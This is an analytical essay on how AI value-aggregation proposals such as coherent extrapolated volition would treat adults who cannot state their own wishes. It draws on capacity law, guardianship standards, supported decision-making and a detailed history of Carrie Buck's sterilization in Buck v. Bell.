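# Capacity-based exclusion and guardianship: what their history of abuse means for AI value aggregation

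## What extrapolated volition, legal capacity and guardianship are

Value aggregation means combining many people's values or preferences into one target for an AI. Any such scheme needs a rule for people who cannot state what they value, such as an adult with advanced dementia or someone born with a severe intellectual disability. Its designers can leave these people out, rely on a proxy, or include them directly. A proxy is any person or system that states someone else's wishes or interests for them, and the obvious candidates are the relatives and carers who already do this every day. Direct inclusion counts a person based on facts about that person, with no capacity test and no human proxy.

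Courts already face a version of this choice. When a judge finds that an adult cannot make certain decisions, the law may take away that person's say, give it to someone else, or arrange help so the person can keep it. No one has built an AI that acts on the combined wishes of humanity, so the legal record is the closest available evidence of how the first two options work in practice.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

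Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known proposal for value aggregation on this scale. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and thought longer. A person's "volition" here is what they really want, which may differ from what they ask for if the request rests on a mistake.

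*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains extrapolated volition with an example. Someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds no orange juice but sees lemonade, and brings that instead, guessing that the person would have asked for it had they known what was there. The friend has corrected one belief in their model of the other person's mind and acted on the result.

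CEV would idealize people's wishes in three ways. First, the AI works out what people would want if they knew what it knows. Second, it considers what they would want after hearing more arguments. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to societies over time, and CEV is supposed to act on that later view. Third, it considers what people would want if they understood themselves better and had some more self-control. Arbital's example is a campaigner who wants green shoes outlawed and believes the motive is pure goodwill, but who would give up the cause on seeing how much of it came from bitterness towards people who wear them.

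To extrapolate a person's volition, the AI needs information about that person. Yudkowsky suggests a complete readout of their brain state or an approximate model of their mind. Neither requires a spoken or written preference, which matters for people who cannot speak. The AI would still need a method for working out the person's wishes from this information, and the 2004 paper describes that method only as "something complicated".

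The AI then looks for agreement among these extrapolated wishes. If nearly everyone would want to avoid some catastrophe but would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI prevents the catastrophe and does not decide the toppings. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might prevail over a weak, self-contradictory preference held by 60%. Taken at face value, this means that a person could be included in the calculation and still carry little weight if the AI found their wishes faint or muddled. The same paper does not commit to these weighting rules, so this warning applies to one version of CEV and may not hold for others.

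The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates and combines. Arbital's version includes all living humans, even young children and members of uncontacted tribes. It excludes animals and the dead, on the ground that living people can still choose to protect or include them if, on reflection, they would want to. A being outside the base may therefore do well, but only through the goodwill of those inside it. The status of people with severe cognitive impairment is less clear. Yudkowsky raised infants, brain damage and Alzheimer's disease in a single passage but did not settle the question.

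CEV's own supporters urge caution. Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI and better suited to a later one. Yudkowsky also tells people not to extrapolate much on each other's behalf. He says a helpful person should stop at the point where a friend would no longer readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives "for their own good". He allows some exceptions, including parents with children. His paper does not discuss guardians, who do this kind of work under court order.

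### Capacity

Capacity is the ability to make a given kind of decision, as judged by a court or clinician. In many Western jurisdictions the law presumes that adults have it, and anyone who claims otherwise must prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, by Jennifer Hawkins and Louis Charland, describes four abilities that almost all theorists require, at least for medical decisions. A person must be able to express a choice, understand the relevant facts, appreciate that the facts apply to them, and reason from the facts to a decision.

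The third of these is the least obvious. Hawkins and Charland describe an elderly woman with dementia whose surgeons wanted to amputate her gangrenous feet. She could repeat that the surgeons thought she might die without the operation, but she also talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. She understood the words but may not have believed they applied to her, and a clinician might find that she lacked the capacity to refuse for that reason.

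Clinicians make most of these judgments during patient care, and judges make others in court. Some writers use "capacity" for the clinician's finding and "competence" for the judge's, but Hawkins and Charland point out that this distinction doesn't hold in practice, since a clinician's finding typically carries legal authority until someone challenges it. In guardianship cases, the judge makes the final decision. *Basis for appointment of guardian for adult*, a section of Washington State's guardianship statute, calls the finding "a legal decision, not a medical decision" and adds that age, eccentricity, poverty or a diagnosis alone cannot justify it.

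Modern practice assesses capacity for one decision at one time. Some decisions demand more than others, and the same person may be drowsy after a dose of medication but clear before the next, or confused on a strange ward but capable at home. Each assessment must still end in a yes or no, because somebody must have the final say. A global label such as "incompetent" instead applies to the person, and can take away their control of money, housing and much else at once. Doctors once assumed that everyone with a mental illness or cognitive impairment was incompetent to make any decision, and many people lost their freedom as a result. Medicine has largely given up global findings, but some areas of law still use them.

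An AI project that used capacity as an entry test would return to assessing capacity globally, because admission to an extrapolation base is a single yes-or-no judgment about a whole person and isn't tied to any particular decision.

Even the modern test does more than measure ability. Many theorists agree that a patient may need more ability to refuse a safe, life-saving treatment than to consent to it, since a mistaken refusal does far more harm. Critics answer that a person's abilities do not change with the stakes. Hawkins and Charland concede that the higher bar seems to be about protecting the patient rather than about ability. If so, a finding of incapacity partly reflects how much risk other people will let the patient take.

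The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which interprets the UN disability convention, goes much further in *General comment No. 1* (2014). It separates mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and the power to exercise them. It argues that skills vary but everyone has legal capacity. It therefore rejects removing legal capacity because of a diagnosis, a choice that others think harmful, or a poor result on a test of decision-making skill, which is the modern functional test. The committee objects that officials apply this test only to disabled people and presume they can accurately assess the inner workings of the mind. Much better assessment would weaken the second objection, which is partly empirical, but not the first.

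### Guardianship and its two standards

Guardianship is a court order giving one person power to decide for another. Some places call it conservatorship, while others use that word only for control of money and property. Procedures differ among American states, but the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Anatomy of a Guardianship* (2023) illustrates the usual course with an invented case. Gloria is 86 and has heart failure and dementia. She lives with her son Felipe, who drinks heavily. Her daughter Sonia visits from another state and finds Gloria malnourished and confused, with her bills unpaid and her bank card missing, so Sonia goes to court.

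Sonia starts by filing a petition, in which she explains why Gloria needs a guardian and who it should be. Gloria must receive written notice, typically 14 days before the hearing. She also needs a lawyer to argue for what she wants, though not every state guarantees her one. To evaluate Gloria, a court investigator may interview her and look at her home, and the judge may order a clinical assessment. Each side can present evidence at the hearing. An uncontested hearing may be brief, with few or no witnesses.

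The judge then decides whether to make an order, which in most states requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. Washington's statute sets three conditions. The person must be unable to meet essential needs for health, safety or self-care, even with support, because they cannot take in information or make or communicate decisions; a guardian must be necessary to prevent a significant risk of harm; and no less restrictive option would meet the person's needs. A full order lets the guardian make almost all decisions. A limited order gives the guardian only the powers it lists, and Washington judges must prefer it if it would meet the person's needs.

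After the order, the guardian files reports with the court, generally once a year. A guardian who manages money must also file an inventory and accounts. The last step is restoration of rights, which many people never reach. Every state has a process for restoring the rights of someone who has improved or has found better support, but the person may not know about it, may not find a lawyer willing to act, and may face a guardian who opposes the request.

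Most guardians are relatives or others close to the person, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guardianship Overview*. The rest are professionals, who generally take their fees from the person's assets, or public guardians for people who have nobody else. The department calls guardianship a "double-edged sword" because it can stop abuse or enable it. It is hard to say how often cases follow the standard procedure, because so little is known about how they move through the courts. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, has begun collecting court data for this reason.

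A guardian may follow either of two standards. Substituted judgment requires a proxy to decide as the person would have decided, and the best-interests standard requires a proxy to choose what is best for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the orthodox ranking in medical cases. A proxy should first follow any written instructions from the person. If there are none, the proxy should reconstruct the choice from the person's past decisions and values, and turn to best interests only when there is too little to reconstruct it from.

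Washington law has a similar ranking. The Washington State Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult* requires a guardian to make the decision the adult would make if able, based on the adult's past and current preferences, and forbids guardians from substituting their own moral or religious values. But if the adult's likely choice would "unreasonably harm or endanger" the adult's welfare or finances, the guardian must instead act in the adult's best interests. The guardian initially decides what counts as unreasonable.

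Substituted judgment and CEV both rely on a choice that nobody has made, the one a person would make under better conditions. In substituted judgment, a proxy tries to work out what the person would choose if they had the missing capacity but were otherwise unchanged. CEV is based on what people would choose if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. It applies to everyone, so people with no impairment would also have a proxy working out what they would have wanted.

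### Supported decision-making

In supported decision-making, helpers assist a person to decide, but the decision remains that person's own. A sister might explain a lease in plain words, or a bank might supply a sign-language interpreter. For someone who does not speak, support can mean learning how that person shows what they like and dislike.

The UN committee wants supported decision-making to replace guardianship. It has told governments that offering support alongside guardianship does not comply with the convention, and in 2025 it urged North Korea to abolish its guardianship regimes, according to the International Disability Alliance (2025). Most UN members have ratified the convention, but the United States has not (Kohn, *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, 2021). American states have mostly added support without abolishing guardianship. The tracker *State Supported Decision-Making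 Laws and Court Decisions*, updated in April 2026, lists at least 24 states, plus the District of Columbia, with comprehensive laws on supported decision-making agreements. The earliest is Texas's 2015 law. At least 18 states require courts or petitioners to consider support before guardianship.

When no one can make out an adult's wishes, the committee rejects the best interests standard and asks for the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Someone else still has to do the interpreting. If the person gives very few signs, this looks much like substituted judgment, although the committee insists that support must never turn into substitution.

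### Three groups of people

Arguments about capacity often group together people whose situations differ. One group once had capacity and lost it, for example through dementia or a stroke. Their past decisions, and sometimes their written instructions, give a proxy evidence of what they wanted, but their concerns may have changed since then. A woman who prized her intellect may have written that she did not want her life prolonged if she had dementia, and may now, with dementia, plainly enjoy gardening and music. An AI extrapolating her wishes would have to start from her earlier concerns, her current ones, or some combination of the two.

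People in the second group have never had capacity for the decisions in question. On the orthodox view, substituted judgment makes no sense for them because there is no earlier autonomous choice to reconstruct, so a proxy can only use the best interests standard. The encyclopedia's entry on substitute decision-making finds this too blunt, because someone who could never weigh up two medical treatments may still love painting or dancing, or be deeply attached to particular people, and a proxy can use this to make a decision quite specific to that person. The idea of reconstructing a point of view stops applying only for people who lack even these loves and attachments, such as infants and people with very severe brain damage.

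The third group is people who have capacity but whom a court or clinician has wrongly judged to lack it. A stroke, for example, can leave a patient with an active mental life and no means of expressing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* warns that even the most direct assessments may miss unusual forms of thinking, especially nonverbal ones, and that the absence of some behaviour or brain activity is weak evidence of a lack of ability. These people do not need anyone to speak for them, except perhaps while they find a way to communicate. But an observer cannot tell some of them apart from members of the second group, so a rule that excludes people who have never had capacity will also exclude some who have it now.

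## What the proposals say about people who cannot speak for themselves

Neither of the two main texts on CEV contains a rule for adults with severe cognitive impairment. The closest is about a page in the 2004 paper, where Yudkowsky mentions infants, "brain-damage cases" and people with Alzheimer's disease while arguing about something else. The later Arbital page gives reasons for including people without power, but its examples do not include these adults. Other writers have proposed much smaller and much larger extrapolation bases.

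### Infants, brain damage and Alzheimer's disease

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky discusses whether the AI should combine people's wishes at all, or instead extrapolate each person separately and give each of them what they want. His main objection to starting with separate wishes is that nobody could undo that choice. No individual's wishes could change the general rules, and any mistake the programmers made about how individuals interact would be permanent. If the AI started from combined wishes, people could still agree later to go their separate ways.

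A second objection concerns infants. Extrapolation adds knowledge and faster thinking, but a six-month-old has no wish to grow up. Yudkowsky points out that the plan to grow up comes from the child's genes and parents rather than the infant's own mind. An AI that served only the infant's wishes might therefore give the child vast knowledge and intelligence but leave it with a baby's concerns, a result he calls "autistic super-infants". He suspects that people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise turn out to have "lacked the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued", at least as other people understand rescue.

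This worry is plausible for infants, but less so for the adults. Someone with Alzheimer's disease once had an adult's wishes, and an AI that started from those would probably find a wish to recover. Someone born with a severe intellectual disability has no earlier self to go back to, and rescuing them could turn them into a person they have never been. Yudkowsky does not separate these cases. A few lines later he also puts "autistics" alongside infants, although many autistic adults can say what they want.

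Yudkowsky introduces these cases by asking whether the reader is sure they don't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority". The figure is illustrative, and the makeup of the other 5% changes. At first they seem to be the people who could not want to be rescued. Later they are libertarians who reject any effect on a person without that person's consent and who, unlike the first group, can argue back. Yudkowsky expects that the 95%, himself included, may decide that people can sometimes affect each other without consent. The majority's idea of rescue would then prevail, which is close to the best-interests standard, with most of humanity as the proxy.

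Yudkowsky wants the programmers to start the extrapolation from "humanity's billions as they exist today", which on its face includes people with dementia and people with lifelong disabilities. They would count in the calculation, but the majority could still overrule them about their own lives.

Yudkowsky imagines humankind setting a minimum standard for minds by defining a range of acceptable starting states and requiring any mind outside the range to grow into it, much as a six-year-old might have to become an eighteen-year-old before choosing what to be next. This is a capacity test, but a court that finds incapacity gives the decision to someone else, whereas the AI would change the person until they passed. That would be ordinary growing up for a child, but an adult with a lifelong disability would be forced to have their mind altered. Yudkowsky offers this as one possibility among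 several. Another is that some far-future civilization would see nothing wrong with super-infants and leave them alone. He says it is not his place to decide.

### What a majority could do

Yudkowsky also considers what would happen if only 20% of people cared about kindness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to disenfranchise them, or to make sure they grew up selfish too. He calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he understood it. His example is about kindness, but the same vote could exclude any minority, including people with severe cognitive impairment.

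How well such a minority could resist depends partly on how much weight the AI gives the minority's wishes. Besides strength and consistency, Yudkowsky proposes measuring distance, which is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a short-distance wish once they heard the explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. By this definition, almost any complicated wish is distant for someone who cannot follow explanations.

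A wish to make something happen weakens with distance faster than a wish to prevent something. Under these rules, a person with severe impairment might keep some power to block the AI's plans but have little influence over what it does. Even the blocking power would shrink if the AI found their objections muddled. Yudkowsky does not draw this conclusion. While revising the paper, he downgraded the rules because he feared they would make the programmers' first design too hard to change. He thought a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the whole process. That power would make it easier to exclude a small group.

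Approximation could also leave people out. Yudkowsky allows that the AI may not need a detailed model of each person. It might estimate, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on a proposal. Such an estimate is good enough for many purposes, but the model could omit a group that made up less than a few percent of humanity without changing the result much. If CEV failed, one of his fallbacks is to extrapolate an "idealized generic human" rather than any actual person.

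One of Yudkowsky's questioners pressed him on whether some rights should be beyond any vote. He refused to build them in. He argues that the AI can learn about rights only from people, so programmers who wrote in their own list would be taking over the world. If he wrote down ten rights, he says, "I would get at least three Wrong." He guesses that humanity's extrapolated wishes would add a bill of rights to the next version of the system. Until then, the main protection is a "Last Judge", a trusted person who looks at the predicted outcome and either approves it or stops it. The judge could prevent an obvious catastrophe, but since they can only accept or reject the entire future, they might hesitate to reject one that was good for most people but left a few without a say.

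Yudkowsky is firmer in opposing extra influence for wiser people, a suggestion he said "smacks of disenfranchisement". He argued that if humanity's best people are not good enough, the AI will have to extrapolate them further, and then it may as well extrapolate everyone. The same argument counts against a capacity test. CEV is supposed to supply knowledge and reasoning that people lack, so it is odd to exclude someone for lacking them.

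### Who counts when they cannot protest

The Arbital page, which Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in August 2023, deals with the boundary more directly. The editors ask why CEV should include very young children, uncontacted tribes and cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival). None of them can currently vote for or against anything.

The editors give four reasons for including powerless living people. Ignoring their wishes seems more like being a "jerk" than ignoring the wishes of the dead. They will live in the future the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the AI left them out. Including them also keeps the boundary simple, which matters because the editors want a Schelling point, a choice people would settle on without negotiating.

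All four reasons extend easily to adults with dementia or a lifelong disability. The reason about relatives is the weakest because it doesn't apply to people who have none, and people with nobody else are the ones who end up with public guardians.

The reasons for leaving out other mammals are different. First, humans might be wrong to think animals matter enough to include, and if animals do matter, extrapolated humans will choose to protect them anyway. Second, animals' extrapolated wishes might be dreadful. The editors imagine uplifted animals choosing to rule as "God-Emperors" over other animals that suffer. Third, people disagree about animals, and including them from the start would favour one side. Anyone who cares about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them.

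The editors notice that a project team could use the first two reasons to exclude everyone but itself, since the team might be wrong to include strangers, and the strangers' wishes might contain some horror. The case for exclusion therefore rests mostly on the third reason. To support it, they add that mammals have no part in sponsoring or permitting the project and are unlikely to get angry about an unfair grab for power. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe "aren't here to protest" either, and the physicist Leo Szilard is dead and cannot complain.

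Infants and many adults with severe cognitive impairment can't protest about CEV. If being unable to protest justified leaving out mammals, it would justify leaving out these people too. The editors give four other reasons for including powerless humans, but two of these also apply to animals. Living mammals will be present in the future too, and some people would be offended on their behalf. The editors tell those people to use their own influence, yet they count a parent's offence as a reason to give a child a separate share. The other two reasons are that ignoring living humans feels worse and that including all of them is a simple rule. Both favour including people with severe impairment, but they depend on membership of the human species, not on the ability to protest, and philosophers disagree about how much species membership matters.

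A commenter on the page doubts that the line is as natural as the editors think, since other people might weight everyone by their current influence or count all humans who have ever lived. The commenter argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the obvious rule would give each person enough influence that they have no reason to oppose the project. The comment is about researchers, investors and regulators, who would lose influence under equal shares. The same rule would give nothing to people who cannot oppose anything.

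The editors' own safeguard also gives people unequal power. They worry that most of humanity, even after extrapolation, might want it to be legal to enslave artificial people. They suggest that the AI first extrapolate everyone's wishes, then accept or reject the result based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If it rejects the result, the AI tries again with all living humans but discards any part of the extrapolation that would not care about others if it had unchecked power. The AI applies the same test to the new result, and a second rejection ends the process.

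People with severe cognitive impairment would mostly have no part in either vote, because the AI would weight votes by contribution. If Yudkowsky was right in 2004 that some of these people's extrapolated minds would lack moral complexity, the filter might also remove those minds for failing a test of concern for others, even though the people themselves wished nobody harm.

Guardianship came up in an online debate about CEV's boundary. One participant suggested that humans might be special because only they can reason about their own preferences. A critic replied that some humans can't do this, so the test would make only some humans special. Someone responded that society already treats these people differently, since it gives them guardians to decide in their interests and does not let them vote. A participant answered that society does value their preferences but they lack the means to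 act on them, and added that CEV does not exclude them.

If that answer is right, much of the case for guardianship disappears under CEV, because a superintelligent AI could provide the means. But the answer is a claim about why courts and legislatures acted as they did, and the participants gave no historical evidence for it. It also explains guardianship better than it explains voting bans. A person may lack the skills to manage an estate, but someone who can indicate a preferred candidate, with help if necessary, already has the means to vote.

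### A smaller base or a larger one

Some CEV supporters would prefer to base it on far fewer people. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, by the pseudonymous writer Phlebas (2011), proposed starting with a small group of distinguished people, such as Nobel Prize winners, partly for practical reasons. Scanning more than seven billion brains may be impossible even after scientists can scan one, and some people would refuse. Similar people also have fewer conflicting wishes, so the AI would be more likely to get a usable answer from them.

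Phlebas also worries that the "relatively primitive values" of humanity as a whole would outweigh better ones. Phlebas concedes that extrapolation might bring "an IQ-80 tribesman" to the same values as a Nobel laureate, but only if the programmers do their job superbly, and thinks it safer to start with more refined values. On fairness, Phlebas calls the loss of a say "a drop in the ocean" compared with the joy and suffering at stake, and adds that the small group might later hand control to everyone.

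An early commenter undermines the case for choosing laureates by pointing out that they differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which CEV would add anyway, and that success in science is no sign of good character. The practical argument, that choosing laureates means scanning fewer people, is stronger. But a random sample, which another commenter mentions, would save just as much scanning without ranking anyone. Everyone would have the same chance of selection, although a small sample might include nobody with a severe impairment.

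The argument about conflicting wishes matters most for this group. It could persuade even designers who would never limit the base to Nobel laureates. If they dropped people to make the answer clearer, they would have the most reason to start with those whose wishes were hardest for the AI to interpret.

At the other extreme, Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, would include every sentient being, meaning any being that can have good or bad experiences. Moret argues mainly by analogy. If the AI extrapolated only men's values, men might decide on reflection to give women's interests equal weight, but women would have to depend on that, and the risk that men would decide otherwise is reason enough to reject the plan. Moret thinks the same kind of risk counts against including only humans. It counts at least as strongly against leaving out humans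 with severe cognitive impairment.

Moret also argues that a being need not be able to reflect on its values for an AI to extrapolate them. Humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so the AI would have to supply the missing abilities in every case. It could start from the desire of every sentient being to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. This would allow an AI to directly include people who have never had capacity. Moret thinks the Arbital page's concern for powerless humans may already cover people with severe cognitive disabilities.

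This proposal would include anyone with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. A doubtful assessment would not remove a patient who seems unresponsive from the base, as long as there was a real chance that they could feel anything. Moret is also wary of relying on what seems fair at the time. Including powerless humans feels obvious today, but earlier decision-makers who followed their intuitions would plausibly have left many of them out.

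In Moret's proposal, the AI adds knowledge and reasoning to a model of the mind and leaves the actual being unchanged, whereas Yudkowsky's idea is to require minds to grow. For real enhancements, Moret borrows conditions under which a human would remain the same individual. The changes should be gradual, the person should keep their memories and many of their relationships, and they should freely and competently choose each step. Compulsory growth would fail the last condition, and an adult with a severe intellectual disability might be unable to meet it.

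The results of this kind of extrapolation are hard to predict. Moret admits to having no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would look like. Extrapolating from a person who has expressed very few wishes is similarly hard, because the AI would have to add so much that the result might depend more on its method than on the person.

Moret is not sure that anyone should try the full proposal. A faulty version might create enormous numbers of digital minds and misjudge their suffering, and opponents might react so strongly that animals ended up worse off. These dangers come mainly from including animals and digital minds, so they are much weaker reasons against including every living human who may be sentient.

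### Who supplies preferences today

AI developers already combine people's preferences, though without extrapolating them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use those predictions to train the first model. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that the people comparing answers are often crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, and that there is little transparency about the process. Another method, constitutional AI, uses a short list of written principles. The only attempt Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found to give the public a bigger part in this method included only US citizens.

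Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from PRISM, a survey with a broader range of participants than most. It covered 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, with samples from Britain and the United States that matched the census. Participants had to imagine instructing an AI model and describe in two to five sentences how it should behave. The average answer was 40 words long, and the median participant took 13 minutes to complete the survey of about 20 questions.

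None of these descriptions shows whether people with intellectual disabilities take part. Occupation, nationality and language don't reveal whether someone has a disability, and a sample can match the census on some characteristics without matching it on disability. The task itself probably excludes many of them, because it requires finding online work, reading English, thinking about an imaginary situation and writing down general principles. Some could do this, and others could with help, but a person who communicates only through gestures or behaviour could not. CEV would in theory avoid this barrier by reading wishes from the brain.

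Those who did take part might still have little effect. Training usually averages everyone's choices into a single model of what people prefer, and a choice between two answers does not record why someone made it or how much it mattered to them. In the PRISM answers, 49% of people asked for truthfulness, but most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. A request that came mainly from people with intellectual disabilities, such as one for very simple wording, could easily disappear in the average.

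## Court records and archives: Buck v. Bell and eugenic sterilization

American states sterilized almost 70,000 people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Forced Sterilization of Disabled People in the United States* (2022). Eugenics was a movement to control who had children, based on the belief that crime, poverty and mental disability were mostly hereditary. Under the eugenic laws, an official put a person in a category such as "feebleminded", and other people then decided whether that person could have children.

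The best-documented case is Carrie Buck's. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court approved her sterilization by eight votes to one. By then she had been given a hearing, a guardian, a lawyer and two appeals. In *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, the legal historian Paul Lombardo (1985) compared the trial transcript with private letters and the minutes of the institution that held her. He concluded that she was not feebleminded and that her lawyer meant to lose.

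### A law written to survive a challenge

Buck was an inmate of the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded (the Colony). Virginia founded it for people with epilepsy. In 1912 the legislature funded it to admit feebleminded people as well, beginning with women aged 12 to 45, to stop them having children. A 1916 law let the superintendent and board give patients any "moral, medical and surgical treatment" they thought proper. The law did not mention sterilization, but within days after it took effect, the superintendent, Albert Priddy, asked the board to approve eight sterilizations.

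A lawsuit soon made him more careful. In September 1916 police arrested Willie Mallory at her home in Richmond while her husband George was working at a sawmill. A commission declared her and two of her daughters feebleminded. Mallory later testified that the examining doctor asked whether she could tell if there was salt in bread and whether she could tie her shoes, then said he could not "get that woman in". By her account, a probation officer told the doctor to write that she was "unable to control her nerves", and he sent her to the Colony.

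Priddy sterilized Willie Mallory and her daughter Jessie. When George Mallory wrote to demand the return of his other daughter, 14-year-old Nannie, Priddy threatened to have him arrested. A court freed Nannie because the commission had not followed the required procedure. Willie Mallory sued Priddy for $5,000. He answered that she had asked for the operation and would probably have died without it, and the jury believed him. But the judge reportedly warned Priddy to stop sterilizing patients until the law changed.

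Priddy asked Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and former state senator, to write a new law. Courts elsewhere had struck down sterilization laws for lacking procedural safeguards, so Strode included many. His law, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to provide for the sexual sterilization of inmates* (1924), covered inmates of five state institutions who had epilepsy, feeblemindedness or certain other conditions that the state regarded as hereditary.

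The superintendent had to petition his own institution's board and give the inmate 30 days' notice. If the inmate had no guardian, a court would appoint one, and the institution would pay the guardian up to $25. The inmate could attend the hearing with a lawyer. The board could order the operation if it found that the inmate was likely to have "socially inadequate offspring" with the same condition, and that sterilization would benefit the inmate and society. The inmate could then appeal to two state courts. Staff who followed the procedure were immune from lawsuits.

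This law considered society's interests as well as the patient's, unlike the best-interests standard. The institution also had a financial interest. Virginia was short of money in 1923, and the governor and the hospital boards supported sterilization partly because it would let patients leave and support themselves. The same boards would decide whether the operation was good for the patient.

In August 1924 the Colony's board approved 18 petitions at a single hearing. Priddy, remembering the Mallorys, suggested testing the law in court before anyone operated. The next month the board considered his petition to sterilize Carrie Buck, who was 18, and chose her for the test.

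### How three generations became "feebleminded"

Carrie Buck had lived with foster parents, John and Alice Dobbs, since she was three or four. In 1923, at 17, she became pregnant. In interviews in 1980 and 1982, she said that Mrs. Dobbs's nephew had raped her while Mrs. Dobbs was away. The Dobbses petitioned to have her committed. They said they had noticed her "mental peculiarity" since birth, although they had not known her then, and that they could not afford to keep her. They later told Priddy they would gladly take her back if he sterilized her. A social worker testified that Mr. Dobbs wanted her in an institution because she was pregnant.

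The trial took place on 18 November 1924. Strode, who represented the Colony, had to show that Carrie was feebleminded and that the condition ran in her family. Of his eleven witnesses, seven had either never met her or would not give an opinion on her mind. One witness thought her antisocial because she had written notes to boys at school. Harry Laughlin, a leading eugenicist in New York, supplied a deposition without examining her. He relied on information from Priddy, who had described the Bucks as part of the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of white Southerners.

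Carrie's mother, Emma, had been in the Colony since 1920. Priddy gave Emma's mental age as nearly eight and Carrie's as nine. On the intelligence scale of the time, both women counted as "morons", the mildest grade of feeblemindedness. In the Supreme Court's most famous line about the family, Holmes called them imbeciles, which was the next grade down. Nobody at the trial had called them that, and the Colony's own evidence contradicted it.

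The third generation was Carrie's seven-month-old daughter, Vivian. The evidence against her was a social worker's remark that she was "not quite normal".

School records would have helped Carrie, but her lawyer did not use them. She had attended school for five years and reached the sixth grade. In her second-to-last year, her teacher described her as "very good" in conduct and lessons. Vivian did well in her two years of school and once made the honor roll. She died of an infectious disease at eight. Carrie married twice, sang in a church choir and read avidly. In the last weeks before she died in 1983, at 76, she could still recall her childhood clearly. Much less evidence survives about Emma, who died in the Colony. She may have had some intellectual disability, although Lombardo thinks her real troubles were poverty and perhaps her sexual reputation.

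These records contradict the main claim against Carrie and undermine the only evidence against Vivian. They also suggest that what really counted against Carrie was being a poor, unmarried mother, which Priddy treated as proof of a mental defect. But the records do not amount to a modern assessment, and a child can do well at school and still need help as an adult.

### The people appointed to speak for Buck

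The court appointed Robert Shelton as Buck's guardian. For at least ten years he was the only guardian appointed for sterilization hearings at the Colony, and he often represented as many as 25 patients at one sitting. The work was so light that he accepted less than the fee the law allowed. A guardian who often objected would have made the board's work much harder, and the court could replace him at any time.

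The board told Shelton to hire "some competent lawyer" for Buck's appeal. He chose Irving Whitehead, a lifelong friend of Strode's who had grown up on the neighboring farm. Whitehead had been one of the Colony's first directors. Until he left the board in 1917, he was the member who proposed approving Priddy's sterilizations, including those of Willie and Jessie Mallory. Two months before Buck arrived, the Colony had opened a building named partly after Whitehead. Six days before the trial, Strode recommended him for a government job.

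Whitehead called no witnesses. He did not mention Buck's schooling, challenge the eugenic theory or question the Dobbses about their motives. In the Virginia appeal, Strode filed a 44-page brief and Whitehead filed eight pages. The state hospitals shared the cost of the test case, and Whitehead eventually received more than $1,000 from it.

Laziness and an obvious conflict of interest could explain these facts. The strongest evidence that Whitehead lost on purpose is in the minutes of the Colony's board for December 1925, after Virginia's highest court had ruled against Buck. Whitehead and Strode appeared together and advised the board to go on to the US Supreme Court because the case was "in admirable shape". Whitehead was telling his client's opponent that she was likely to lose. Lombardo concludes that "he failed because he intended to fail", and the minutes are hard to explain in any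 other way.

Whitehead made a better case only after the Supreme Court had ruled. When the ruling provoked protests, he asked the justices to rehear the case and argued for the first time that competent doctors all over the country disputed the benefits of sterilization. His request shows that he knew the argument. The Court refused to rehear the case, and on 19 October 1927 Priddy's successor, John Bell, sterilized Buck.

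The false capacity finding and the disloyal representation were separate failures. A loyal lawyer could have exposed the false finding. A more accurate test might also have saved Carrie Buck, but Shelton spoke for other people in the Colony who did have severe intellectual disabilities, and they would still have had a guardian who did almost nothing. Lombardo also warns against treating Buck's ability as the main objection to her sterilization, as if the operation would have been acceptable for someone whom the law described accurately.

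### Holmes's reasoning

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes began his majority opinion, which is only a few paragraphs long, with the procedure. After listing the notice, the guardian, the hearing and the appeals, he found that "the rights of the patient are most carefully considered". He was right that every step had followed the statute, but the trial record did not show who had paid the guardian or what Whitehead had done at the Colony.

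Holmes then accepted the legislature's declaration that these conditions were hereditary and the trial court's finding that Buck would probably have children like herself. He saw no legal basis for rejecting either. Whitehead had offered no evidence against them, so little in the record would have made Holmes hesitate.

Holmes argued mainly by analogy that, since the nation sometimes asks its best citizens to give their lives, it may ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He added that such people often do not feel it as a sacrifice, but he offered no evidence that this was true of Buck. At her hearing, when Strode asked whether she had anything to say, she had answered, "No sir, I have not, it is up to my people."

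Holmes also relied on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, an earlier ruling on compulsory smallpox vaccination. He wrote that its principle was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and ended the paragraph with "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The comparison is weak because the penalty for refusing vaccination in *Jacobson* was a five-dollar fine, and vaccination does not permanently take away the ability to have children.

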